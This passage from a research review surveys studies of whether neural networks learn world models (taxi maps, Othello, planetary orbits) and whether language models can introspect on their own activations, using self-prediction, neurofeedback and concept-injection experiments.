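Here u_T and u_X are the vectors for the two intersections. After the edit, the model chose the move that would have been right from T in 93% of 200 cases. It never did so without the edit, and it did so in only 8% of cases when the researchers used vectors for random intersections. The model also represented the streets, though less perfectly. When the researchers added an intersection's vector and gave the model a move, the vector for the correct next intersection grew more than any other for 76.6% of streets.

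Beckmann and colleagues attribute most of the illegal turns to interference. The model packs its vectors for more than 4,500 intersections into a small part of the residual stream, so many of them overlap. Training rides typically began 9 moves from the destination, but the rides used to draw the map began 32 moves away. Late in a long ride that was still far from its destination, the signal for the true intersection weakened, and the vector for a wrong one could become the strongest.

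Adding the correct intersection's vector after every move raised the share of rides with no illegal turns from 91.5% to 97.3%. In a harder detour test, which forced the model to take its least likely legal turn, the same change raised success only from 63.1% to 71.9%. The model seems to have an accurate map, but this change did not prevent most of the detour failures.

Using the same method, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of the intersections in the shortest-route model. The random-walk model was trained on about 40 times as many tokens, but the amount of data is probably not the main reason for the difference, because a third model, trained on 1.7 billion tokens of slightly varied shortest routes, reached only 17.1%. The training data for both shortest-route models contained very few ways of reaching each intersection, so the models could predict their training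 routes without a general map.

Longer training also helps. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained a transformer on the random walks for six passes instead of one. With random detours at 75% of turns, 85% of its routes were valid, compared with 74% in the original study. The share rose to 95% when they also trained the transformer so that a small extra network could predict its next internal state from the current one and the next token. Training it to predict several tokens ahead worked equally well on this test.

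### The inductive bias probe

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues proposed the inductive bias probe, which tests what a model does with new tasks. They train the model a little further and examine how it extrapolates. Despite its name, the probe does not read the model's activations.

One of their examples is a walker on a line of five positions, who starts at position 1 and can move left (L), move right (R) or stay. The sequences R and RRL both end at position 2, while RR ends at position 3. The researchers first train a model to predict the walker's moves. They then give every position a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tune the model on 100 labelled sequences and record its predictions for other sequences. They do this 100 times, each time with new labels and the same pretrained model as the starting point.

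There is no correct prediction for a position whose label the model has not seen. But if the model extrapolates from the walker's position, R and RRL should get the same prediction in every round, and R and RR should often get different ones. Let φ(x) be the true state after sequence x, and m_D(x) the prediction after fine-tuning on dataset D. The two scores are

respecting state = P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′))

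distinguishing state = 1 − P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′))

where the probabilities are over pairs of sequences and datasets. The researchers rescale both so that 0 means uninformative and 1 means perfect. A model that always predicted 1 would respect state perfectly but fail to distinguish any states, so neither score is enough alone.

All five architectures in the study always predicted legal moves for the walker, but the transformer scored only 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it. An LSTM, a recurrent network, scored 0.78 and 0.92. This is probably because a transformer can look up earlier moves at any step, so, as Teoh and colleagues argue, ordinary training puts no pressure on it to compress the past into a summary.

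Positions 2, 3 and 4 all allow the same three moves, and every architecture confused such positions more than it confused positions with different legal moves. The same was true of Othello boards. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to output the full board, its board was often wrong but still allowed exactly the right next moves, so the model had recovered enough of the board for its original task.

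A model with this grouping may still have learned the full structure. In the random-walk taxi model, the vectors for 91% of intersections were closest to the average for intersections with the same legal turns, yet the model could still tell nearly all of them apart. The grouping also limited the damage from interference, because when the model confused two intersections, a turn that was legal at one was often legal at the other.

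Pretraining can help with tasks about the state even when a model's probe score is low. The Othello transformer scored no better on the probe with pretraining than without it. But when the researchers trained it to judge which colour had more discs, pretraining raised its accuracy from 75.4% to 95.6%. The probe measures what a model does with very few examples, when its inductive bias matters most.

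### Orbits without forces

In the study's best-known experiment, Vafa and colleagues asked whether a transformer that had learned to predict planets' orbits had also learned anything like Newton's law of gravity. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which is enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law that also applies to many other problems.

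They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and recorded the planets' positions at intervals of a week or six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, used the bins as tokens, and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on 20 billion tokens. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planets had not moved.

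Under Newton's laws, the future of an orbit depends only on its current state, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers fine-tuned the transformer on 100 small datasets, in each of which the output was a different linear function of the state. With numbers as outputs, the probe measures how close two predictions are across all the datasets:

I(x, x′) = −E_D[(m_D(x) − m_D(x′))²]

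It then compares this with the same quantity for an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state. The transformer matched the oracle poorly, often giving similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar states.

The researchers next fine-tuned the transformer to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where G is a constant, m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. They gave it the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits of the eight planets in our solar system. Its predictions for the other points were poor, while an oracle that averaged the two most similar labelled states did well. There was therefore enough data for a model that already had the right state.

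Finally, they fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of solar systems. They then described its predictions using symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers. The search found a different law for each of five samples, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). It recovered Newton's law every time when applied to the oracle's predictions.

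The results show that the transformer's predictions did not follow Newton's law, but these formulas are not evidence that the network contained five other laws. The search could use only addition, multiplication, sines, cosines, exponentials and reciprocals, and it returns its best formula even when nothing fits well.

A more serious worry is that the task might have been impossible. The force depends on the planet's own mass, but that mass has almost no effect on the orbit, so it cannot be inferred from the positions. The researchers dealt with this by including two labelled points from every test orbit in the fine-tuning data, since only the distance varies within an orbit. The transformer still failed, as did another pretrained on pairs of bodies with similar masses.

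They also ran a smaller test on three general language models: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun, with the strength of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. The prompt did not say that the numbers were forces. Because the masses in a solar system are fixed, the force was a constant divided by the squared distance from the sun, and the ten known values were enough to find that constant. Across five solar systems, most of the results were poor. Unlike the transformer trained only on orbits, these models had Newton's law in their training text, so they failed to recognise where it applied. The models are now several generations old and were not fine-tuned for the test, so the results are weak evidence about what current models can do.

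### From Kepler to Newton

The orbit results depend on choices that have little to do with physics. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, point out that each of the 7,000 bins began training with an unrelated random vector, so the starting vectors contained no information that bin 3,500 was next to bin 3,501. In the trained transformer, a linear probe recovered a bin's coordinate from its vector with an R² of only 0.86. The network would struggle to calculate a force from a distance when it represents positions this roughly.

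In small experiments with a point moving back and forth along a line, they found that the error of this learned map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D the amount of training data. Using ten times as many bins therefore requires about 14 times as much data for an equally good map.

Giving the network continuous coordinates removes the problem, but small errors then grow when the network predicts many steps ahead, because it takes its own predictions as input. Eventually the predicted planet flies off or falls into the sun. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to the earlier positions during training, so that the network learned to handle inexact input. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins.

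The network still did not use forces. When it was given 100 earlier positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). This suggests that the network fitted an ellipse to the whole path and continued the curve. When Liu and colleagues limited the network to the last two positions, the results reversed, and the R² for the force rose to about 0.999.

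Two positions are enough because of how Newton's laws work. For a short time step Δt,

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

where r is now the planet's position and a its acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. With only two positions, calculating the acceleration is a direct way to get the next one.

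This is good evidence that the original failure was not a general inability of transformers, but weaker evidence that they can discover physical laws. Liu and colleagues already knew that Newton's laws need only two positions, and they removed the information that made fitting an ellipse work better. The networks with longer contexts predicted more accurately, so someone choosing by prediction error alone would have rejected the Newtonian one. All the simulations used the same sun, so the networks could not learn how force depends on mass. The evidence for the forces comes from linear probes, and Liu and colleagues did not repeat the test of adapting the model to new tasks.

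Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, came closer to doing so while keeping the coordinate bins. They trained transformers on orbits, then fine-tuned them with 25 force labels per orbit. They measured the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true forces, which is 1 when the directions match. Ordinary training gave an average of 0.34, and the best of nine variants gave 0.54, which is still far from 1. That variant predicted each planet's movement relative to its star, and an additional training objective linked changes in its internal state to the planet's movement. Its advantage persisted on more elongated orbits and with heavier stars, but each variant was pretrained only once.

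In the same study, training the network to also predict angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit, reduced its average error in forecasting positions over five runs from 0.86 to 0.14. The variant with the best ordinary forecasts was not the one that learned forces best. So even among models with some physics built into their training, prediction accuracy did not reliably indicate what else they could learn.

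### When a coarse model is enough

Kepler's ellipses exactly describe the orbit of a single planet around a sun, so calling them a shortcut seems harsh. *Physical AI* (2026) argues that an internal state only has to preserve the distinctions needed to answer the questions people intend to ask. By this standard, the long-context network had a good model of orbits, and a network that groups Othello boards by their legal moves has a good model for choosing legal moves.

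People often later want a model to answer questions it wasn't trained on. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) states as a proposition that a state sufficient for prediction need not be sufficient for control. A model that only predicts observed events can learn which events occur together without learning what would happen if someone acted differently. The shortest-route taxi model, for example, found excellent routes until something pushed the taxi off them. The argument for coarse models is therefore a fair defence of a network that will only do the task it was trained for, but it gives little reassurance to a scientist who hopes to extract a law of nature from a network.

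### Old and new patterns in motor cortex

Experiments on monkeys show how learned structure can make some new tasks easy and others hard. In a brain-computer interface, electrodes record neurons in the motor cortex, and a program called a decoder turns their activity into cursor movements. *Emerging ideas and tools to study the emergent properties* explains that the recorded neurons are the decoder's only input, so researchers know exactly how any pattern of activity will move the cursor.

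Because the neurons do not vary independently, their joint activity stays mostly within a small region of the possible combinations, called the neural manifold. In 2014 Patrick Sadtler and colleagues recorded roughly 90 neural units in monkeys and described this region with about ten dimensions. They then changed the decoder, either so that existing patterns could still produce every cursor movement or so that good control required patterns outside the manifold.

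For example, suppose two neurons always fire at the same rate, u₁ = u₂, and the cursor's speed depends on u₁ + u₂. If the new decoder uses −(u₁ + u₂), the monkey can succeed with the same patterns by producing the high one where it used to produce the low one. If the new decoder instead uses u₁ − u₂, the cursor will not move until the neurons start to fire at different rates.

The monkeys generally learned the first kind of change within hours but made little progress on the second in a single session. In 2019 Emily Oby and colleagues gave monkeys several days to practise the second kind. Their control improved, and new patterns of activity accounted for the improvement.

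The constraint therefore limited how quickly the animal could learn new patterns from its existing ones, but the same neurons could eventually produce them. One possible cause is poor feedback. *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour* reproduced the difference between the two kinds of learning in a simulated network whose connections changed in response to a learned feedback signal. If the animal has to learn how its neural activity relates to errors in the cursor's movement, it has the least useful feedback for patterns it has never produced.

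Fine-tuning on 100 examples loosely resembles a single session with a new decoder, although fine-tuning can change every weight with exact gradients, which a brain presumably cannot do. Failure shows that the new function is far from what pretraining produced, but the network may still be able to learn it. More training on the same examples is not always enough. When Vafa and colleagues increased the fine-tuning of the Othello transformer from 10 steps to 500, its score for distinguishing boards rose only from 0.59 to 0.63, and its score for respecting them fell from 0.78 to 0.71. The larger improvements with taxis and planets came from changing what the networks had trained on, how they received their input or what they had to predict.

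## Do a model's reports about itself use anything an outside observer lacks?

In the cursor experiments, monkeys saw the effect of their own neural activity on a screen and learned to change that activity. Researchers have similarly given language models scores computed from their activations to test whether the models can predict or control them. This is one of several ways to test whether a model's statements about itself draw on its internal state or only on what anyone could get from the text. Much of the evidence that language models introspect is also consistent with their using only the text. It is harder to dismiss the findings that models can predict their own short answers better than other models can, and that they can partly report decision rules they acquired in training.

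### Definitions of introspection

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) define a model as introspecting on a fact about itself if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the first model's training data and the same question, does not. A model that correctly names the company that made it would probably fail this test, because its training data or prompt is likely to contain the answer.

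In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic set four criteria for a model's description of its internal state to count as introspective. The description must be accurate. It must be grounded, meaning that a different state would have led to a different description. It must also be internal, meaning that the state's influence on the description doesn't pass through the model's earlier output, as it does when a model rereads its answer and remarks that it keeps mentioning volcanoes. And the model must draw on an internal representation of that state (a metacognitive representation) rather than translate the state directly into words.

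These criteria can all be met even if an outsider has the same information. But if an outsider can work out the answer from the text, the model may have done so too, so its accuracy alone does not show that the report is grounded. Some researchers therefore look for privileged access to information that a model's internal states encode but its input and output text do not reveal, as Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) do in *In-Context Neurofeedback*.

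Whether a model has privileged access to its own states depends on which observer it is compared with. A model's weights and input fully determine its activations, so anyone who has both can compute them. In 2025, Siyuan Song and colleagues proposed a stricter standard, which requires a model's report to be more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

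### The sentiment example

Suppose a model reads a hostile film review and answers that the review is negative. The answer depends on activations that represent the review's sentiment, and editing those activations could change the answer. But Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that nobody takes sentiment analysis as a sign of introspection. The answer is about the review, not the model. Everything a transformer writes depends on its activations, so if that dependence were enough for introspection, every output would be introspective.

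A second-order representation would instead be about the model's representation of the review. Its content would be something like "I represent this review as negative", which could be true even if the model had misread a favourable review. Singh and colleagues compare this with reflection in programming, where a program can obtain descriptions of the values in its memory and act on them, as well as using the values as an ordinary program does.

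An accurate report doesn't show whether a first-order or a second-order process produced it, because both can produce the same words. Singh and colleagues suggest looking for other signs of a second-order process. A representation of "I guessed this answer" should be active for many kinds of guess, and later processing should use it, for instance to hedge. It should also respond to guessing rather than to a cue that usually accompanies it, such as an unusual word in the question, when researchers separate the two. They treat these signs as strong but not conclusive evidence, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another.

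### Predicting one's own answers

Binder and colleagues asked models to predict properties of answers they had not yet given. A typical question describes a prompt, such as a request to continue "Near the summits of Mount", and asks what the second character of the model's response would be. If the model would continue with "Fuji", the right answer is "u". Asking for a property rather than the response itself matters because the model could otherwise ignore the hypothetical wording and just answer the prompt.

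Without special training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer to that type of question. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour from six sets of tasks and tested it on six other sets without chain of thought. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

To find out whether this used privileged access, they also trained other models on the same facts. Each number below is the accuracy of one model at predicting the behaviour of another or of itself:

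| Model making the prediction | Predicting Llama 3.1 70B | Predicting GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Llama predicts itself better than GPT-4o predicts Llama, and capability cannot explain this because GPT-4o is the more capable model. A shortage of data does not explain it either, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. The much weaker GPT-3.5 had only a 0.8-point advantage when predicting itself.

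The trained models also learned to predict percentages that their training examples left out. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second character is then "a" 70% of the time, but the fine-tuning data included only the most likely result, not its percentage. On a task of this kind, training Llama on its own behaviour reduced its average prediction error from 23.0 points to 8.7. GPT-4o trained on Llama's behaviour had an error of 21.3 points.

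In another experiment, after GPT-4o had learned to predict its own behaviour, Binder and colleagues changed that behaviour by fine-tuning the model on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training data included no hypothetical questions. On prompts where the model's behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. This is some evidence that the predictions are grounded in the model's actual behaviour, but fine-tuning alters many things at once, so it is a much less precise test than changing one activation during a run.

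Binder and colleagues propose that the models simulate themselves. In the Mount Fuji example, the middle layers would compute "Fuji", as they would for the original prompt, and later layers would extract the "u". This would explain why the models could not beat the guesser when the response was long. A model cannot write a whole film review in a single pass through its layers, so it cannot use this method to predict whether the review would be favourable.

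Self-simulation gives a model access that a different model lacks. It does not require a second-order representation, because the later layers need only represent the word "Fuji", not the fact that the model would say it. The model also has no advantage over someone who can run it on the original prompt and get the answer that way. The result may therefore not count as introspection by the stricter standard of Song and colleagues.

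The advantage also disappeared on a more practical task, predicting whether Llama would give up its answer when a user questioned it. Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%. Both beat the 50% expected from guessing, so without the comparison to GPT-4o, Llama's accuracy would have looked like self-knowledge.

### Reporting decision weights

Self-prediction concerns what a model will say. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether models can report how they decide. They invented 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of choice to make: Macbeth always chose between flats, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The options differed in five attributes, such as a flat's floor area and ceiling height. Each decision-maker gave every attribute a random weight w_i between −100 and 100 and chose the option with the higher total

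w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₅a₅

where a_i is the option's value for attribute i on a common scale. Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each decision-maker, without stating the weights. They then presented 5,000 new choices and estimated from the answers which weights each model was using. The estimates matched the intended weights well, with correlations of 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini. In separate conversations, they asked each model how heavily it was weighing each attribute.

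The weights GPT-4o reported correlated at 0.54 with the weights it actually used, and GPT-4o mini's correlated at 0.50. The original models, which had not been fine-tuned, answered the same questions with weights that had almost no correlation with the ones the fine-tuned models used (0.10 and −0.01), so common sense about what people want in a flat cannot explain the reports. The fine-tuned models also could not have inferred the weights from their own choices, because no conversation contained both a choice and a report.

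A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the weights. People's reports are imperfect too, and the highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues cite for them is about 0.80. The models were also moderately accurate about choices they had not been fine-tuned to make, with correlations of 0.46 and 0.40, but this is weaker evidence of self-knowledge because ordinary preferences are easier to guess.

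How the information gets from the choices to the reports is unknown. A model might examine its decision process when asked, or fine-tuning on Macbeth's choices might also have stored a description of Macbeth's tastes that the model retrieves like any other fact. Plunkett and colleagues say they did not test which of these happened. The experiment also concerns lasting preferences, which an outsider can estimate by watching enough choices, as the researchers did. The models therefore have privileged access compared with an observer who sees only one conversation, but not compared with one who can ask for another 5,000 choices.

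### Temperature and grammar

Other apparent successes failed when researchers added an outside observer. One concerned temperature, which controls how randomly a model's tokens are chosen. The software divides each token's logit by the temperature T before applying softmax. With three tokens whose logits are 2, 1 and 0, the first has a probability of 87% at T = 0.5, 67% at T = 1 and 51% at T = 2. This step comes after the network has produced its logits, so the network never receives T. Only the tokens that the software picks carry any trace of it. A model could detect a high temperature if the text contained many tokens to which it had given low probabilities.

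In 2025 Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan reported that a language model could identify its sampling temperature after generating a sentence. According to Aoki and colleagues, Song and colleagues then showed that the model's reports followed the style of the text. When asked for a "crazy" sentence, the model generally reported a high temperature across the range of settings tested, and when asked for a "factual" one, it reported a low temperature. A different model given the same prompt and sentence could infer the temperature just as accurately.

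Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald had run a more systematic comparison on grammar in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025). A model's knowledge of grammar is visible in the probabilities it gives to sentences. For a pair such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here", one can measure its preference as

log P(first sentence) − log P(second sentence)

We can test a model's knowledge of grammar by comparing the probabilities it assigns to sentences, or by asking it which sentence is grammatical. If its answers draw on its own knowledge, they should match its own probabilities more closely than they match those of a very similar model. A study of 21 open-weight models found no evidence of this, although the models judged grammar well by both methods.

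This test is demanding because only the judgements on which two models differ could reveal self-access, and models with nearly the same knowledge of grammar differ on few. It is still the right comparison, because without it a high correlation between a model's answers and its probabilities would look like introspection, when both may only reflect which sentences are grammatical.

### Labels computed from activations

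Neurofeedback seems to offer a more direct test, because the experimenter computes the right answer from the activations themselves. In the human version, a person watches a signal derived from their brain activity, such as a circle that grows and shrinks, and tries to change it. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*, who are not the team behind Othello-GPT, adapted this to Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models. They used short first-person descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. For each sentence, they averaged the activations at one layer over all its tokens to get a vector h̄, and gave the sentence the label 1 if

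w · h̄ > θ

and 0 otherwise. Here w is a chosen direction and θ is the median, so that about half the sentences get each label.

Some of the directions came from a probe for moral acceptability. Others were principal components, which are directions at right angles to one another, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. The prompt contained a series of labeled sentences, and the model had to label a new one. Accuracy rose with the number of examples. It was highest for the moral direction, and higher for the early principal components than for the later ones. A classifier with access to all the activations was much more accurate than the model.

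The control task asked the model to imitate one of the labels. When it could write its own sentence, its activations moved clearly in the requested direction. When the researchers supplied a random sentence as its answer, they still moved, but much less. Li and colleagues measured the effect with Cohen's d, the difference between the average results for the two labels divided by their standard deviation. For each targeted component g, they compared the effect on that component with the average effect on all the components they measured:

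precision(g) = |d_g| / average over k of |d_k|

The average precision was above 1 for components 1 to 32 and below 1 for components 128 to 512. The researchers concluded that models can control a "metacognitive space" of between 32 and 128 dimensions, while the smaller Llama's residual stream has 4,096. They likened this to the finding that animals learn to produce patterns of neural activity more easily when those patterns lie inside the neural manifold.

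The estimate is rough because they targeted only seven components, and none between the 32nd and the 128th. They also found that prompts targeting an early component usually moved it less than prompts targeting something else did, which fits badly with the idea of aiming at a chosen direction.

### Classifiers that see only the input

An outside observer may be able to guess a label from the text alone, even if the label was derived from the model's activations. If a direction in the activations separates kind acts from cruel ones, anyone who reads "I told my baby I loved her when she cried" can guess that sentence's label. Singh and colleagues tested how much of the results such guessing could explain.

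For the moral direction, Singh and colleagues shuffled the moral labels at random before training the probe. The new probe still defined a direction in the activations, but one unrelated to morality. The models' accuracy at predicting this probe's labels fell almost to that of always giving the more common label. However, with at most 500 examples and thousands of activations per sentence, even an observer who saw every activation could not have identified the direction for certain. They therefore repeated the test using a Qwen model that accepts much longer inputs, with enough examples to determine the direction, and got the same result.

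For the principal components, linear classifiers trained on the same number of examples predicted the labels at least as well as the models did. The classifiers used only the average of each sentence's initial token vectors, before any layer had processed them. This average contains no information about what the model does with the sentence or about the order of its words.

They obtained a similar result for a study of conflicting beliefs. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) gave models false statements that contradicted what the models had learned, such as that the capital of France is Rome. They measured how strongly the activations encoded each answer, sorted the strengths into three groups, and asked the model to predict the group from labelled examples. Llama 3 70B predicted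 the correct group 46% of the time for the true answer and 54% for the false one. A classifier that received only the initial vectors for names such as "France" and "Rome" scored 50% and 55%. Perhaps the strength of a belief depends largely on how common the names are.

This comparison is less even than the one for principal components, because the model had 30 examples to learn from while the classifier trained on 450. The classifier result shows that the names contain enough information, but not that a model could have extracted it from 30 examples. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also found that injecting a vector for the false answer changed the model's predictions in the expected direction. Singh and colleagues reply that the same change would occur if the model computed its prediction from the names, since the injection alters the representation of one of the names.

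### Fifty turns with the same sentence

The control results also have a simpler explanation. A model asked to imitate the label given to kind sentences can write another kind sentence, and its activations will change accordingly without the model using any information about them. Aoki and colleagues argue that this explanation remains possible even when the researchers supply the sentences, because the model may have been preparing to write something kind before they replaced its answer.

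In one version of the experiment, the model was given no labelled examples and was told to repeat one sentence on every turn. After each turn, it received a score from 0 to 100 and had to make the next score as high as possible, without being told what the score measured. The score was a probe's estimated probability, as a percentage, that the sentence was positive in one condition, 100 minus that number in a second, and random in a third. If the model could control the activations that the probe read, they should have moved in opposite directions in the first two conditions.

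Aoki and colleagues tested four Llama and Qwen models with probes for sentiment, morality and truth at five depths, and also asked the models to judge the sentence themselves. Over 50 turns, the middle-layer probe's output for positive sentiment rose in all three conditions. Of 120 comparisons between the first two conditions, 45 showed a significant difference in the expected direction. Chance alone would not explain that many, but 19 of the 45 came from Qwen3-8B and only six from the larger Qwen3-32B. All the effects were below half a standard deviation. Aoki and colleagues call them small, though by the usual convention half a standard deviation is a medium effect.

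Some of these differences might not involve control. Because the sentiment probe's output tended to rise anyway, the model would have received rising scores in the first condition and falling scores in the second. If a conversation that is going well makes the activations more positive, the probe's output would end up higher in the first condition even if the model did not try to raise it. This is only a conjecture, but it would fit with sentiment accounting for 24 of the 45 significant results and truth for only eight.

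### One model writes and another is scored

Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, tested both explanations in October. They used 42 scores, most of them based on directions or shapes in the activations with no obvious meaning. On their scale, 100 points is the distance from near the lowest score of ordinary sentences to near the highest. In the first experiment, one model wrote sentences, a second model read them, and the score came from the second model's activations. If a model used access to its own activations to choose sentences, it should have done better when the score came from those activations than when it came from another model's.

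Gemma-4-31B moved its own scores by 24 points over 20 turns, and Qwen3.5-27B moved its own by 11. But they moved other models' scores by similar amounts. No model showed a significant advantage in moving its own scores after adjustment for how well each model wrote and how easily each model's scores moved. A model therefore doesn't need privileged access to itself to make these gains. A good writer can learn from the scores which sentences raise them, even when the scoring rule is obscure.

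In the second experiment, the researchers inserted the same sentence as the model's reply on each of 30 turns. They compared instructions to raise the score with instructions to lower it, and subtracted the results of sessions with random scores. Seven of the ten models showed no control. In the other three, the scores under the two instructions differed by 1.8 points (Qwen3.5-27B), 1.1 points (Qwen3.6-27B) and 0.4 points (Gemma-4-31B). These effects are tiny, but a conversation that is going well would not easily explain them, because they are averages over all 42 scores, most of which have nothing to do with mood. Baldelli and colleagues do not know how the scores in the text influence the activations, and they do not call the effect introspection.

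Li and colleagues can still claim that models learn from examples to predict and shift quantities derived from their activations, and that some directions are much easier than others. But their range of 32 to 128 dimensions may measure how many properties of a sentence a model can learn from labelled examples, rather than how much of its own state it can monitor. Singh and colleagues can claim that the prediction tasks do not require access to activations. They have not shown that the models lacked this access, and they acknowledge that a better version of the task might show that models have it.

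Aoki and colleagues were right that writing suitable sentences could account for most of the apparent control. The later fixed-sentence results are some evidence that something else also contributes, at least in a few models. All the neurofeedback experiments used open-weight models with at most 70 billion parameters, so stronger models might do better. Even a large effect would not settle whether models have second-order representations, because a score in the text could change how a model processes a sentence without the model representing that change.

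## Can a model notice a change made to its own activations?

In the neurofeedback experiments, a careful reader of the text could often guess the right answer without seeing any activations. Concept injection prevents this by changing the model's activations but not the text. The experimenter then asks whether the model notices a change. Some models report these changes and almost never report one when there was none. They are worse at naming the injected concept, and several open-weight models could not tell an injection from an odd instruction in the prompt.

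### How concept injection works

Lindsey, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, made a vector for each of 50 words, such as "dust", "poetry" and "oceans". The model reads the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the word, and the experimenter records the residual stream at one layer, at the last token before the reply. Subtracting the average for other words removes whatever all such prompts have in common:

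v_c = h(c) − average of h(w) over other words w

The result is a concept vector for the word c. The experimenter later adds it at the same layer, while the model is processing a different conversation:

h′ = h + αv_c

where α is the strength of the injection. In that conversation, a researcher explains that they can inject "thoughts" into the model's network and will do so on half of the trials. The model replies "Ok". The researcher then asks whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. The injection begins just before this question and continues throughout the answer.

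The model has to report the injection before it visibly affects the text, because otherwise the model could infer the change from its own reply. Anthropic contrasts the experiment with Golden Gate Claude, an earlier demonstration in which the company artificially strengthened a model's representation of the Golden Gate Bridge. That model talked about the bridge incessantly, but seemed to recognise this only after it had mentioned the bridge repeatedly.

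Asking a yes-or-no question first also makes the test harder to pass by accident. A vector for "bread" makes a model more likely to write "bread", so when asked what it is thinking about, it may answer "bread" without having recognised anything. But "yes" has no such link to bread, so if the model answers "yes" when asked whether there has been an injection, some further step has to connect the vector to that answer.

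### Results in Claude models

Lindsey counted a trial as a success if the model reported an injection, named the right concept, did so before otherwise mentioning the word, and stayed coherent. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best setting, an injection strength of 2 at a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. Opus 4 did about as well, and the other Claude models did worse. None of the publicly released models reported an injection in 100 trials where nothing was injected.

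The failures varied with the strength and layer of the injection. With a weak injection, the model usually noticed nothing. With a strong one, it lost track of the question, and in one case claimed to see a speck of dust. When the injection was in a late layer, the model sometimes denied it, then corrected itself after writing the concept word. In another case, the model denied any injection and then remarked that the ocean remained calm.

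Abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal" worked best. Random vectors worked much less well. Even when they were as large as a concept vector at strength 8, the model reported an injection in only 9 of 100 trials.

Lindsey also tested whether models use their earlier states without being asked to introspect, by inserting an out-of-place word, such as "bread", as the model's reply and then asking whether the model had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 normally called the word an accident. If Lindsey had also injected a vector for "bread" into the activations before that reply, the model was more likely to accept the word as its own. The text was the same in both cases, so the difference must have come from the activations.

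Lindsey lists several limits. Most trials fail. When a model adds that a thought feels intrusive or out of place, the experiment cannot confirm that description, and the model may have invented it. Injection also puts a model in a state it never encounters in training or ordinary use. The experiments did not identify a mechanism, and they provide only indirect evidence that the model represents its own state, Lindsey's fourth criterion for introspection. The Claude models are also several generations old, so the 20% figure is weak evidence about current ones.

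### A general push towards yes

An injection might simply make a model more likely to answer yes to anything. Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions that it normally answers with no, and found no increase in yes answers. The result was different in smaller models.

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, measured the logit for "YES" minus the logit for "NO" in Llama 3.1 8B. For the detection question, the difference averaged −3.96 without an injection. A strong injection at the earliest layer raised it by 3.19 to −0.77, which still favored "NO". The same injection raised the difference by 3.22 for factual questions, such as whether people can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999. Llama's apparent detection was therefore entirely a general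 shift toward "YES".

Counting answers, as Lindsey did, can hide a shift like this. Suppose an injection adds 3 to the difference between the yes and no logits. The probability of yes stays below 0.1% for a question where the difference starts at −10, but rises from 12% to 73% for one where it starts at −2. A model might therefore never say that the Earth is flat but often say that it detects an injection, even though the injection shifted the logit difference by the same amount for both questions.

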